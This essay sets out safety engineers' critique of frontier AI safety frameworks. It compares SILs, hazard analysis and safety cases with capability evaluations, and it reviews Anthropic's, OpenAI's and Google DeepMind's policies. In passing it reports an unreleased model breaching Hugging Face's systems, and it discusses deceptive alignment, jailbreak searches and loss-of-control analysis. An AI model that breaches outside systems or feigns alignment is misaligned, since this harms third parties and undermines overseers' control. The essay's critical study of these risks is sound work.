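# The safety-engineering critique of frontier AI safety frameworks

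## What safety engineers require and what frontier AI frameworks contain

Safety engineering is the discipline of keeping technical systems, such as nuclear plants, aircraft and railways, from harming people, property or the environment. Safety engineers follow an established sequence of steps, at the end of which they must show that the remaining risk is small enough to accept. A frontier safety framework, which is a newer kind of document, is an AI developer's published policy for tying safeguards to the dangerous capabilities of its most advanced models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have one. Their models are general-purpose, meaning they are built for many tasks. The developers have borrowed terms from safety engineering, such as "safety case", and several safety engineers object that they did so without adopting the practices those terms refer to.

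The most prominent of these critics is Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023), which she wrote while at the security company Trail of Bits, warned that using safety terms without the matching rigour can give people a false sense of assurance about an AI system. Khlaaf and her AI Now colleague Sarah Myers West extend this argument to defence in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025). They argue that a general-purpose model in a military system must meet the same limits on risk as any other safety-critical system, meaning one whose failure could cause death, serious property damage or environmental harm. Feakins, Habli and Morgan, a group at the University of York, make a narrower criticism in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). They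 find that frontier AI researchers write safety cases in ways that depart from established methods, but they think parts of the practice are promising and want it repaired.

### The order of work in established assurance

A hypothetical chemical plant has a reactor vessel that bursts if the pressure inside gets too high. The numbers in this example are invented, but the steps follow the usual order.

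The engineers begin by describing the system and its use: which chemicals go in, at what temperatures, who works nearby, and who may change the settings. Feakins and colleagues put this scoping at the start of all safety management. It comes first because the same vessel poses a different danger in a desert than next to a school. Makers of automated vehicles call the stated conditions the operational design domain.

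The next step is hazard analysis, the systematic search for the ways a system in a given use can cause harm, with their causes and controls. A hazard is a potential source of harm, here the build-up of pressure, and the burst is the hazardous event. One method is the hazard and operability study, in which a team goes through the design line by line and asks what would happen with too much flow, too little or none. In fault tree analysis, engineers start from the accident and work back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. In failure modes and effects analysis, they start from each part that might break and work out the consequences.

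Khlaaf warns against carrying fault trees and failure-modes analysis over to AI. Both grew up around random breakdowns of hardware, whereas software and learned models can do harm while every part works as designed. She prefers an analysis of the whole system, on the pattern of the US military standard MIL-STD-882E. (Two years later Khlaaf and Myers West name both methods among the established activities that AI developers wrongly replace with looser ones. That sits awkwardly with the earlier warning, unless they mean the larger system around the model.)

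The engineers then rate the risk of each hazard, which combines the probability of a harm with its severity, using either numbers or a grid. The grid that Khlaaf adapts from the military standard has four grades of severity and five of frequency. In one of her examples, a neural network classifies skin lesions. The hazard is that the training data under-represent some groups of patients, the trigger is a doctor using the network on non-white skin, and the possible effect is the network classifying a cancer as benign. She rates this risk 2B, meaning critical severity and probable frequency. The engineers rate the risk again after each countermeasure and repeat the process until no undesirable risk remains.

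The team needs a risk threshold to know when to stop. Someone must act if the risk is above this level, but they may accept it if it is below. The international guide that standards writers use defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Khlaaf and Myers West trace the setting of such limits to the American nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr. Who should set them for AI is a separate dispute. Suppose the plant's regulator tolerates a fatal burst 0.00002 times a year, or once in 50,000 years of operation.

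In some countries, an operator must keep reducing risk even after meeting that figure. British safety regulation is based on the principle that risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The operator must keep reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. A plant that already meets its limit would therefore still have to install an extra pressure sensor if doing so were a cheap way to reduce the risk.

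### From a tolerable risk to a safety integrity level

The team can now derive safety requirements. An ordinary requirement, such as "The vessel shall produce ten tonnes a day", specifies what the owner wants the vessel to do. A safety requirement addresses a hazard that arises while the vessel is doing it. Engineers first try to remove the hazard, perhaps by using a milder reaction. If they cannot, they reduce the likelihood or severity of the harm, often by adding a safety function. At the plant, this is a valve that cuts the feed as soon as a sensor detects excess pressure.

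How reliable does the valve have to be? Suppose that the pressure climbs to a dangerous level 0.1 times a year, once a decade on average. Each time, the plant makes a demand on the valve, and a burst follows only if the valve fails:

accident frequency = demand frequency × probability of failure on demand

0.00002 = 0.1 × 0.0002

The valve and its controls may therefore fail on at most 0.0002 of demands, which is 1 in 5,000, or 0.02%. Engineers express such targets as a safety integrity level (SIL), a grade from 1 to 4 that states how reliably a safety function must work. For functions that a plant calls on only rarely, Khlaaf and Myers West give these bands:

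| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 |

The valve needs SIL 3, with a risk reduction factor of 5,000, if every failed demand causes a fatal burst and there is no other safeguard. If a separate relief device works nine times out of ten, the valve may fail on 1 demand in 500, which is SIL 2. If there is no relief device and the dangerous pressure arises every year instead of every ten years, the valve may fail on only 1 demand in 50,000, which is SIL 4. Engineers therefore need to know the accident, the tolerable frequency and the demand rate in the plant where the valve will sit before they can set its SIL.

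Software complicates this. Hardware parts wear out at measurable rates, but software defects are systematic, so the same conditions produce the same fault until someone changes the design. Khlaaf explains that software developers therefore meet a SIL by applying more rigorous techniques as the level rises, under standards such as IEC 61508 for industrial control systems or ISO 26262 for road vehicles. She concedes that neither approach is possible yet for machine learning. Nobody can assign failure rates to a learned model's novel faults as they can for control equipment, and techniques such as formal verification do not transfer because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. Feakins and colleagues add that their own field has long had reservations about SILs. Because AI developers cannot yet calculate failure rates for learned models, the critics' complaint concerns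 the steps that come before that calculation and what developers may claim without it.

### Evidence, acceptance and the years in service

Once the plant is built, the engineers verify that the valve and its controls meet the safety specification, and validate that the system serves its purpose in its real surroundings without unacceptable risk. The defence sector calls this whole process test and evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV).

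The results go into a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. At the plant, the objective is no more than 0.00002 fatal bursts a year. The argument uses the demand rate and the valve's reliability to show that the plant meets this objective. The evidence is test records and design analyses, and the scope is one vessel with certain chemicals at certain pressures. The reader presumes that the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

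British nuclear regulation formally introduced the safety case in 1965. According to Buhl and colleagues, other industries adopted it after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, because developers who only had to follow fixed design rules had little reason to examine the safety of the whole system. Buhl and colleagues also report that there is hardly any empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, though most practitioners believe they do, and that some safety researchers think they create false confidence. Engineers call a safety case "paper safety" when it merely confirms what its writers had already decided.

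The York group's remedy for paper safety, as Feakins and colleagues describe it, is to start the safety case at the beginning of development and maintain it until the system is retired. They compare this to an aero engine, which people trust because of decisions its makers took throughout the design, with test flights as one piece of evidence among many. Someone who did not write the safety case examines it, and the industry's rules set how independent that person must be.

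Some risk always remains after all safety measures are in place. At the plant, this residual risk is roughly one burst in 50,000 years. A named risk owner, or "duty holder", has to accept it or pay for more protection. The operator then keeps a hazard log, watches for faults and changes in use, and revises the safety case when either turns up. If the pressure surges turn out to come every year, the SIL 3 valve is no longer good enough and someone has to act.

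### The parts of a frontier safety framework

A frontier safety framework covers an organisation and all its advanced models, whereas a safety case covers one system. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. The practice remains mostly voluntary, but legislators have begun to build on it. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

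In the basic design, the developer names a capability that would make a model dangerous (the capability threshold) and tests whether the model has it (a capability evaluation). If the model reaches the threshold, the developer applies stronger safeguards and releases the model only once they are in place. Before 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* followed this design almost exactly. Anthropic could deploy a model under its existing safeguards, called AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), if the model's capabilities were far enough below the thresholds. It could also deploy a model that had passed a threshold if the ASL-3 safeguards were in place and a follow-up assessment had confirmed that the model needed no further safeguards. Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time.

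OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, whose second version dates from April 2025, has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model at the High level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. A model at the Critical level must also have safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, recommends which safeguards to use.

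In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. After further evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on September 1 that it did, making Astra the first model OpenAI placed at that level. By OpenAI's account, the model, given suitable tools and access, could find unknown flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without human direction. In November, OpenAI released a second model rated Critical, GPT-6 Cyber, which was built to find and exploit security flaws. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI's researchers had used it to find 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla classed as high in severity. OpenAI gave the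 model only to a small group of vetted customers. A Critical rating therefore determines who gets a model and under what protection, but does not by itself keep the model off the market.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Like Anthropic, it has also written safety cases into its framework, as Feakins and colleagues note.

Both Anthropic and OpenAI have moved away from the plain conditional in 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4 and in force since July 8, sets out four thresholds:

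- significant help to people with basic technical training in making known kinds of chemical or biological weapons
- the ability to stand in for the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop new ones
- heavy reliance on AI systems that could plausibly carry out sabotage with catastrophic results later on
- automation of research in fields where fast progress could upset international security, with AI research itself as the one that Anthropic tests for now

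For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do itself and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry should do. It recommends that developers across the industry make "a strong argument" that the harm will not occur. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations alone, because the world might be less safe if one developer paused while others continued.

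Anthropic will treat the fourth threshold as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include automated research. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if a normal year multiplies effective scale by 9, a doubled year multiplies it by 81. These figures measure what models can do and how fast they improve. None of the four thresholds specifies a tolerable frequency of harm, the figure from which the engineers at the chemical plant worked out everything else.

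Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months in place of a release test for each model. The report must cover the threats, the evidence on what the models can do, the safeguards, the absolute risk that remains after them, and whether the benefits justify that risk. The remaining risk is close to what engineers call residual risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff, are something like risk owners, since they decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for deployment. When the case relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose much the same danger anyway, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. Outside review is required only in limited circumstances.

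Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* after one of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The April 2025 text appears to be the last published version. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post of November 18, describes three stages: research in sealed-off computing environments, use by OpenAI's own staff, and release to outsiders. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next, and OpenAI's new processes include safety cases. The checks now begin in training, which partly resembles the through-life thinking that the York group found missing. Whether the safety cases resemble a nuclear operator's depends on the claims they contain and the limit against which those claims are judged.

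Feakins and colleagues see several parallels between the two practices. What AI researchers call a threat model, a specific way in which a model might cause harm, corresponds to a hazardous event. System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, partly serve as a hazard log. They also suggest that Anthropic's safety levels and DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels are potential analogues of SILs, but this match is weaker. A SIL grades a protective function by how often it may fail, while a Critical Capability Level marks how dangerous a model's abilities have become. Anthropic's levels are closer to SILs because they name sets of safeguards. In its current policy, Anthropic describes the ASL-3 protections by type (classifiers that block dangerous requests, access controls, rewards for people who report ways around them) and asks that the classifiers be at least as robust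 as its first ones, but it gives no failure rate for any of the protections.

A frontier AI safety case could in principle have such a limit. In an illustrative sketch, Buhl and colleagues define unacceptable risk as an annual probability of at least one in ten million that a system causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths. They do not claim that a case on these lines would be sound, but they are clear that it would have to show more than that the developer followed its own framework. It would also have to explain why a model below the capability thresholds stays below the limit on risk.

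## The charge that familiar safety terms have been redefined

Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI developers of "safety revisionism", by which they mean replacing established safety methods and terms with ill-defined alternatives. Their main examples are the word "safety" itself, "safety case" and "red-teaming". Engineers take each of these terms to mean that someone has done a certain kind of work. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that if developers use a term more loosely, an official who knows only the older meaning may approve a dangerous system.

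### Safety and alignment

AI researchers use "safety" in several senses, including value alignment, the aim of building AI systems whose goals and behaviour match human values. Khlaaf concluded in 2023 that alignment is one type of system requirement, because requirements express the intent or needs of the people with a stake in a system, and these reflect their values. Safety, by contrast, concerns harm, which a system can cause even when it does exactly what people intended.

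Suppose a hospital's doctors want an AI model to cut each patient's record to one page. The model meets this requirement well, and the doctors are pleased. But one patient's page has no room for a severe reaction to penicillin twenty years ago, and a doctor who reads only that page prescribes penicillin. A team looking for hazards in the summaries might have caught the problem and written a safety requirement, such as "Every summary shall list all recorded allergies", even if no doctor had asked for one.

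An alignment researcher could answer that doctors also want their patients to live, so a properly aligned model would have kept the allergy in. The definition of alignment that Khlaaf quotes is broad enough to cover this. But she anticipates the objection, arguing that a complex system can cause unforeseen harm however good the intent behind it, so someone still has to assess the risks. Evidence that a model has good goals doesn't establish what will happen when a hospital relies on it. This part of her argument holds up well because it doesn't depend on a narrow definition of alignment.

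Khlaaf's further claim that alignment should not count even as a subset of safety is harder to defend, because she also says that safety covers failures to carry out the intent, and a model that pursues a goal its developer never intended is such a failure. Feakins and colleagues call misspecified goals a well-established hazard, and their worked example of a safety argument includes deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals, as one of its two hazardous events.

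In 2025, Khlaaf and Myers West dismissed much of the concern about alignment as speculation that credits models with autonomy. An incident in 2026 undermined that dismissal. An unreleased OpenAI model breached Hugging Face's systems, harming an outside company in a way OpenAI had not intended. This was a safety failure by Khlaaf's definition as well as an alignment failure.

### What a safety case is for

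Khlaaf and Myers West found that Google DeepMind did not use "safety case" as engineers do. The company described a "safety case with red-team validation", which it used to set a target for how robust its safeguards had to be. Khlaaf and Myers West object that this reverses the order of work. At the chemical plant, the engineers set the valve's target first, and the safety case then showed that the plant met it. If the safety case produces the target, a reviewer has no outside standard to judge the safety case against.

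Critics also object that Google DeepMind listed the safety case as a mitigation, alongside measures that make a model less dangerous. In safety engineering, a safety case is where a team works out how the system could cause harm and shows that its safeguards are good enough.

Khlaaf and Myers West criticize what Anthropic called an "affirmative case", in which it wanted to argue that its models would not, acting on their own, undermine the company's safety measures or cause a large-scale catastrophe. They point out that Anthropic put no number on this claim and left "catastrophe", "undermine" and "autonomously" undefined, so a reviewer could not say what evidence would verify it.

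The criticism of Google DeepMind was already out of date when it appeared in April 2025. Khlaaf and Myers West cite the May 2024 post that launched the framework. Two months before their paper, Google DeepMind (2025) had redefined a safety case as "an assessable argument" showing how it had brought severe risks down to an acceptable level. A governance body inside the company would review the argument, and general release would require its approval. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, has almost the same definition in its glossary. The company now uses the term as engineers do, for something that supports a claim rather than sets a target.

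Google DeepMind requires a safety case only when a model reaches a Critical Capability Level, and the case supplements the company's assessment of residual risk. If a model reaches none of the company's capability thresholds, the company deems the risk acceptable without a safety case. The York group recommends starting a safety case at the beginning of development. Google DeepMind's framework does not call for this, although the company may update a safety case after release.

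When Google DeepMind argues that the risk of misuse is acceptable, it may take into account what other companies' public models can already do. A plant operator could not defend a weak valve by pointing to a weaker one at the plant next door. The reasoning makes more sense for AI, because someone who can already get help with a weapon from another company's unguarded model gains little from a second one. But this argument shows only that the new model adds little risk, not that it is safe, and an official who knows safety cases from the nuclear industry could easily miss the distinction.

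Anthropic has largely dropped the language of safety cases. In the current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, "safety case" and "affirmative case" appear only in the list of past changes, where the company says that safety case methods inspired its 2024 version. Anthropic now recommends that developers make "a strong argument". The York group's remark that Anthropic writes safety cases into its framework therefore applies to an earlier version. OpenAI, by contrast, includes safety cases among its new processes.

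Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) still keeps close to a form that a safety engineer would recognise. It sets out the company's argument about misaligned models as eight numbered claims, some divided into smaller claims, with sections for definitions and limitations. One claim is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and another is that the company's analysis of possible threats is sufficient. But a safety engineer would also want to know what frequency of harm Anthropic means when it calls a catastrophe "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

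### Two kinds of red-teaming

In cybersecurity, a red team stages a realistic attack on an organisation to find out whether its staff can detect and stop it. A red team hired by a bank might send a false invoice, steal a password and work its way towards the payment system, while the bank's managers watch how long the security staff take to notice.

AI developers usually use "red teaming" in a different sense. Their red teams probe a model for harmful output, and the developers use the results to improve its safeguards. Khlaaf and Myers West think engineers would call this boundary testing or stress testing, which means feeding a system extreme or unusual inputs to find unknown ways it can fail. They find it inadequate even as a stress test. An engineer who stress-tests a valve can check the result against a specification. A tester who gets a chatbot to describe a poison has found a weakness,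 but nobody can say how much it matters without a defined use and a safety requirement. Khlaaf and Myers West add that the safeguards built on such tests have repeatedly proved brittle.

Describing AI red-teaming as probing for bad output slightly oversimplifies current practice. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated system that looks for jailbreaks, or ways around a model's safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal for the system to match or exceed the combined ability of the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find jailbreaks. Anthropic compared the system with bounties run against its biological weapons classifiers between April 20 and September 11, and considered the goal met on October 6.

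This exercise has an attacker, a defence and a standard of comparison, so it is closer to the security meaning than Khlaaf and Myers West suggest. It still differs from the bank's exercise because it looked for jailbreaks without testing whether Anthropic's staff would notice someone using one. Outperforming the bounty hunters also does not establish how often a determined attacker would succeed.

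Google DeepMind uses "red-teaming" in both senses within one document. It says its security measures may include red-teaming that simulates well-resourced hacking groups, and a page later it lists red-teaming as a way to test safeguards against misuse of a model. The glossary does not define the term, so readers must infer its meaning from context.

### Whether the terms have misled anyone

Khlaaf and Myers West worry that borrowed safety terms lead duty holders to approve systems that have only "a veneer of safety". In their account, a duty holder deciding whether to accept a system's risk takes such a term as evidence that the system complies with established safety practice, but the developer has not done the work that the term implies.

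The claim that the terms send a signal is plausible. Khlaaf and Myers West accept that the same style of structured argument can be used for other purposes under the general name "assurance case". They object that calling it a "safety case" in defence implies agreement with military standards. AI researchers have encouraged the association. According to Feakins and colleagues, Buhl and colleagues and, earlier, Clymer and colleagues introduced safety cases by pointing to the industries that already use them. The *International AI Safety Report* and the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities, then took their definitions from those two papers. Some policymakers may therefore have met the AI version of the term first.

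There is much less evidence that duty holders trust the signal. Khlaaf and Myers West name nobody who approved a system because of a borrowed term. Their closest example is Task Force Lima, a US Defense Department group set up to work out how to evaluate general-purpose models for defence. It chose to evaluate capabilities instead of using traditional safety methods, which shows a developer's approach spreading into government, but they don't show that safety vocabulary persuaded the task force. They also say that Israeli forces used general-purpose models to translate intercepted communications in Gaza and that the translations were faulty, but they don't suggest that anyone relied on a safety case.

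One of the critics' own examples counts against them. Jane Rathbun, the US Navy's chief information officer, warned that commercial models had inherent security vulnerabilities and were "not recommended for operational use cases". She was only one official, but the terms might have misled people in her position, and they evidently had not reassured her.

People have relied on developers' frameworks in other ways. GovAI notes that legislators built on them. In April 2026, the commentator thezvi complained in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had broken promises people had relied on. But those promises, mainly not to release models that might be unsafe, were in ordinary English, and trusting them is different from mistaking Anthropic's documents for the nuclear industry's.

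The clearest example of possible confusion involves researchers. Feakins and colleagues describe a paper in which Bowen and colleagues say that British military standards require only a single compelling safety case, after which testing can stop. Feakins's group questions this reading, since the Ministry of Defence expects safety work to continue throughout a system's life. The group thinks Bowen and colleagues may have got the idea from the AI literature. If so, the looser use of the term damaged the reputation of the original practice, which is nearly the opposite of what Khlaaf and Myers West fear.

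Khlaaf and Myers West say only that the terminology "can mislead", and safety engineers do treat something as a hazard before it causes an accident. But those engineers would also estimate how likely the accident was. Approval records that cite a developer's safety case would help with that estimate, but Khlaaf and Myers West offer none. The danger they describe is plausible, but its size is still unknown.

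### Borrowing the industrial record

The York group's objection to loose terminology holds even if no one has been misled. Feakins and colleagues reconstruct the case for AI safety cases roughly as follows. Safety-critical industries have used safety cases successfully and have techniques that AI developers can adapt, so AI developers should use safety cases too. But if developers adopt the name and none of the relevant techniques, the industries' experience gives them no reason to use the method.

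Critics give examples of safety-engineering techniques that changed when they were applied to AI. In one AI safety case, the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, without an argument explaining why the evidence supports it. In another paper, researchers propose turning safety case arguments into hard standards, although regulators who use safety cases do so partly to avoid rigid rules. They also recommend reviewing "risk cases" alongside safety cases. The British Ministry of Defence had already considered and rejected risk cases, whose inventors meant them to replace safety cases.

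Every article in Feakins and colleagues' survey draws on the safety literature in some form, and many use its notations. The argument therefore works better as a matter of degree. Experience in other industries supports AI safety cases only to the extent that those cases keep whatever made the originals work.

Nobody knows exactly what produced the track record of safety cases, and Buhl and colleagues found little evidence that they work at all, so the record supports both sides less than they would like. AI researchers could also stop appealing to the record and argue that setting out claims and evidence in order helps reviewers, whatever the method's history. The York group suggests that people who present evidence of safety at deployment without a grounding in established techniques should call it something other than a safety case.

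### Words that differ between industries

Safety engineers don't agree on every word either. Khlaaf concedes that "fault", "error" and "failure" have no consistent meaning across standards, and she has to choose one international standard to follow. Even definitions of "safety" vary. Khlaaf's 2023 definition covers monetary assets, her 2025 definition with Myers West mentions military assets, and Feakins and colleagues say that their field increasingly counts some psychological harms. A defender of the developers could say that AI is another industry with its own usage, and that a new meaning need not mislead anyone if its users define it openly.

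This defence works well for "safety case" as Google DeepMind has used it since February 2025, but poorly for "red-teaming", which the company leaves undefined. It also overlooks that an engineer who follows a published industry standard can't change its definitions by herself, while a company can change its own glossary. Google DeepMind changed its definition of "safety case" on its own authority between 2024 and 2025. The new definition was better, but the company could make the next one worse. An official who hears the term in a sales meeting may also never see the glossary.

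*We need a new way to measure AI security*, the Trail of Bits post that presented Khlaaf's 2023 paper, called on the field to agree on its terms and adapt existing techniques. The company had a commercial interest, since the post also advertised its new AI assurance service. Still, a shared standard would answer the complaint about terminology better than company glossaries would.

Replacing the borrowed safety terms would not answer the complaint about rigour, as Anthropic's change of wording shows. A company that asks for "a strong argument" does not falsely imply a connection with nuclear or military practice. But a reviewer still needs to know which harms the argument covers, how the developer looked for them and how much risk would be too much.

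## Capability evaluations in place of hazard analysis

Safety engineers start from a system in use and work out how it could hurt someone, whereas frontier AI developers start from a model and test what it can do. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that developers have let capability testing replace hazard analysis. In their view, a capability, however well measured, is not a hazard in the engineering sense because it is not tied to a particular context.

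Engineers begin a hazard analysis with a description of the system, its users and its surroundings, and a list of the losses they want to prevent. They produce a list of hazards, each with its causes, a rating, controls and a remaining risk that someone must accept. In a capability evaluation, testers score a model on a set of tasks against a pass mark, and the developer uses the score to determine which safeguards to apply.

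### One coding assistant, examined both ways

Suppose a hospital uses an AI coding assistant to maintain the program that calculates children's drug doses. The children's ward replaces its scales, which sent weights in kilograms, with new ones that send pounds. A programmer asks the assistant to connect the new scales, but nobody tells it that the units have changed, so it writes neat code that treats the new numbers as kilograms. The program then records a 20 kg child as weighing 44 kg. For a drug that doctors give at 10 mg per kilogram, it recommends 440 mg instead of 200 mg.

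If the team had done a hazard analysis before the change, one entry might have looked like this:

| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The program calculates a dose from a weight in the wrong unit |
| Causes | Nobody told the assistant the unit; the reviewer trusted tidy code; all the test data came from the old scales |
| Severity | Catastrophic, because an overdose can kill |
| Likelihood | Occasional |
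| Controls | The program rejects any weight without a unit; the team tests each change with data from every type of scales; a pharmacist approves changes to dose calculations |
| Residual risk | Catastrophic but remote; the hospital's chief executive must accept it or pay for more protection |

Meanwhile, the developer of the model behind the assistant runs a capability evaluation. It gives the model 40 tasks, each to break into a simulated company network without human help. The model succeeds at 3, which is below the developer's threshold of 20, so the developer releases it with its ordinary safeguards. If the model had reached 20, the developer would first have added stronger safeguards, such as filters on requests for help with hacking.

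The evaluation could not have revealed the problem with the scales. A score of 40 would not have protected the child, because even a brilliant programmer has to know which unit the scales use. But the hospital's team would probably never have asked whether the model could help someone break into a different hospital, because that harm lies outside the system they are responsible for. The developer can check for it once on behalf of all its customers.

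Each side also needs the other's results. If the hospital later connects the assistant to its live network, the team will want to know what damage the assistant could do there, and only someone who has tested the model can tell them.

### The 2022 hazard analysis of Codex

OpenAI once used capability evaluations and hazard analysis together. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company assessed Codex, a language model it had fine-tuned on public code from GitHub. Khlaaf did this work while at OpenAI, where her four co-authors were on staff.

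The team assessing Codex's hazards evaluated the model's capabilities first, and admitted that this order might seem counter-intuitive. An engineer who analyses a pump already knows roughly what pumps do and how they break. Nobody had that knowledge of a model like Codex, so the team had to find out what it could do before judging which harms were likely. Codex could handle relations between two or three variables in a program but struggled with four or more. It never wrote correct code for programs that had to run several processes at once. It also could not design software from general requirements, such as those for an aircraft.

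The team then searched for hazards under six headings: the uses people might make of Codex, its alignment with what users intend, the design of the surrounding system, law and regulation, defence and security, and effects on the economy and the environment. They took their five grades of likelihood from the US military standard MIL-STD-882E. They wrote new definitions of severity, because they thought the usual ones left out harms that language models can do:

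- Catastrophic harm includes death, permanent total disability and irreversible damage to the environment.
- Critical harm includes injuries, manipulation or discrimination that may put several people in hospital, and errors with serious consequences for many people.
- Major harm means injuries to a few people, or errors with serious consequences for them.
- Minor harm has no long-term effects.

Each combination of severity and likelihood leads to a decision:

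| | Frequent (A) | Probable (B) | Occasional (C) | Remote (D) | Improbable (E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic (1) | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Undesirable | Acceptable with review |
| Critical (2) | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Undesirable | Undesirable | Acceptable with review |
| Major (3) | Unacceptable | Undesirable | Undesirable | Acceptable with review | Acceptable with review |
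| Minor (4) | Acceptable with review | Acceptable with review | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |

"Unacceptable" means the company must stop and fix the problem at once, and "undesirable" means upper management must decide whether to accept the risk. The hospital's dose hazard would start at 1C, which is unacceptable. The controls would bring it down to 1D, which is undesirable, so the chief executive has to sign.

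Khlaaf and colleagues published three simplified entries from their analysis. In one, a programmer gives Codex code that contains a bug, and Codex continues it with more bugs, which leaves the finished software open to attack. They rated this hazard 2B and judged that tools that scan code for flaws, further training and better documentation would bring it down to 2C. In another, Codex writes code that sorts people by characteristics such as gender or race in ways that harm some groups. This hazard was also rated 2B before controls and 2C after them. On the team's grid, a 2B hazard is unacceptable and a 2C hazard needs a decision from upper management. They do not say who at OpenAI made that decision for either hazard.

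The remaining entry concerns malicious people who use Codex to build weapons or other safety-critical systems. The team rated this harm 1E, meaning catastrophic but improbable, because Codex could not do the work. They proposed limiting how much code a user could request, and thought this would change the rating to 3E. This is strange because such limits should make the harm rarer, but the team lowered its severity instead. They conceded that it was still an open question how far any control lowers a rating.

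A year later, Khlaaf criticized this analysis. She still preferred the military standard, but she found it unclear how anyone could carry out the assessment across the many applications of a general-purpose model. She thought headings such as "application" and "system design" were too broad to lead an analyst to particular hazards. She proposed specifying the conditions of use first and then examining them one at a time. Her new method left out estimates of likelihood because they would require techniques that researchers in machine learning and social science had yet to develop.

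Her admission about likelihood matters for the comparison with capability evaluations. Nobody had failure rates for Codex, so the letters on the grid are a group of experts' judgements. Readers can use a hazard analysis of an AI system to decide where to look and what to fix first, but they can't yet use it to determine how often the harm will happen.

### Random failures and systematic ones

Khlaaf's warning against using failure-modes analysis and fault trees on AI is based on the difference between random and systematic failures. Engineers can guard against random failures by adding a spare. If two independent pumps each fail on 1 day in 100, both will fail on only 1 day in 10,000.

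Two copies of an AI model don't give the same protection, because their failures are systematic. If the model misreads 1 scan in 100 because its training data contained few patients of a certain kind, a second copy will tend to misread the same scans. The pair's error rate stays close to 1 in 100 and may be far higher in a clinic that treats many such patients.

Her other reason is that an analyst who examines a system part by part will miss harms that arise from how the parts interact. In the hospital, the scales, the assistant and the dose calculation all worked as their makers intended.

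In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view when choosing methods for studying a frontier developer. They rejected failure-modes analysis and fault trees because both trace an accident to the failure of individual parts. They also pointed out that a fault tree needs a clear triggering event, and people may lose control of an AI system so gradually that there isn't one. They rejected hazard and operability studies because these assume a well-defined process and no adversary.

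Component methods still have a place in AI because a model runs on ordinary hardware and software. Khlaaf cites research in which a simple numerical error in the surrounding code made a vehicle accelerate out of control. She argues that the analysis of components should be part of a wider analysis of the system.

### Hazard analysis of frontier AI since 2025

One method for that wider analysis is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which engineers already use in aviation, rail and defence. They treat safety as a control problem. They list the losses they want to prevent, then diagram who or what controls each process and what feedback each controller gets. For each control action, they ask how it could be dangerous and why that might happen.

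In the hospital, one control action is the pharmacist's approval of a change to the dose program. Four things could go wrong: the change goes live without her approval, she approves a change that is wrong, she approves a change after it has gone live, or her approval of one change stays valid for later ones she never saw. She might approve a wrong change because she has already approved 200 harmless ones and now reads only the assistant's summary. In that case, no part has broken, and a test of the model would not have revealed the danger.

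Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, tried STPA on a published scenario in which an AI company does its own research with a model it doesn't fully trust. He first reviewed developers' safety frameworks and found only unstructured ways of identifying hazards, such as workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts. Developers do think about how harm could come about before they decide what to test, so the claim that capability evaluations have replaced hazard analysis is slightly too strong. But they had not described a systematic way of checking that they had missed nothing.

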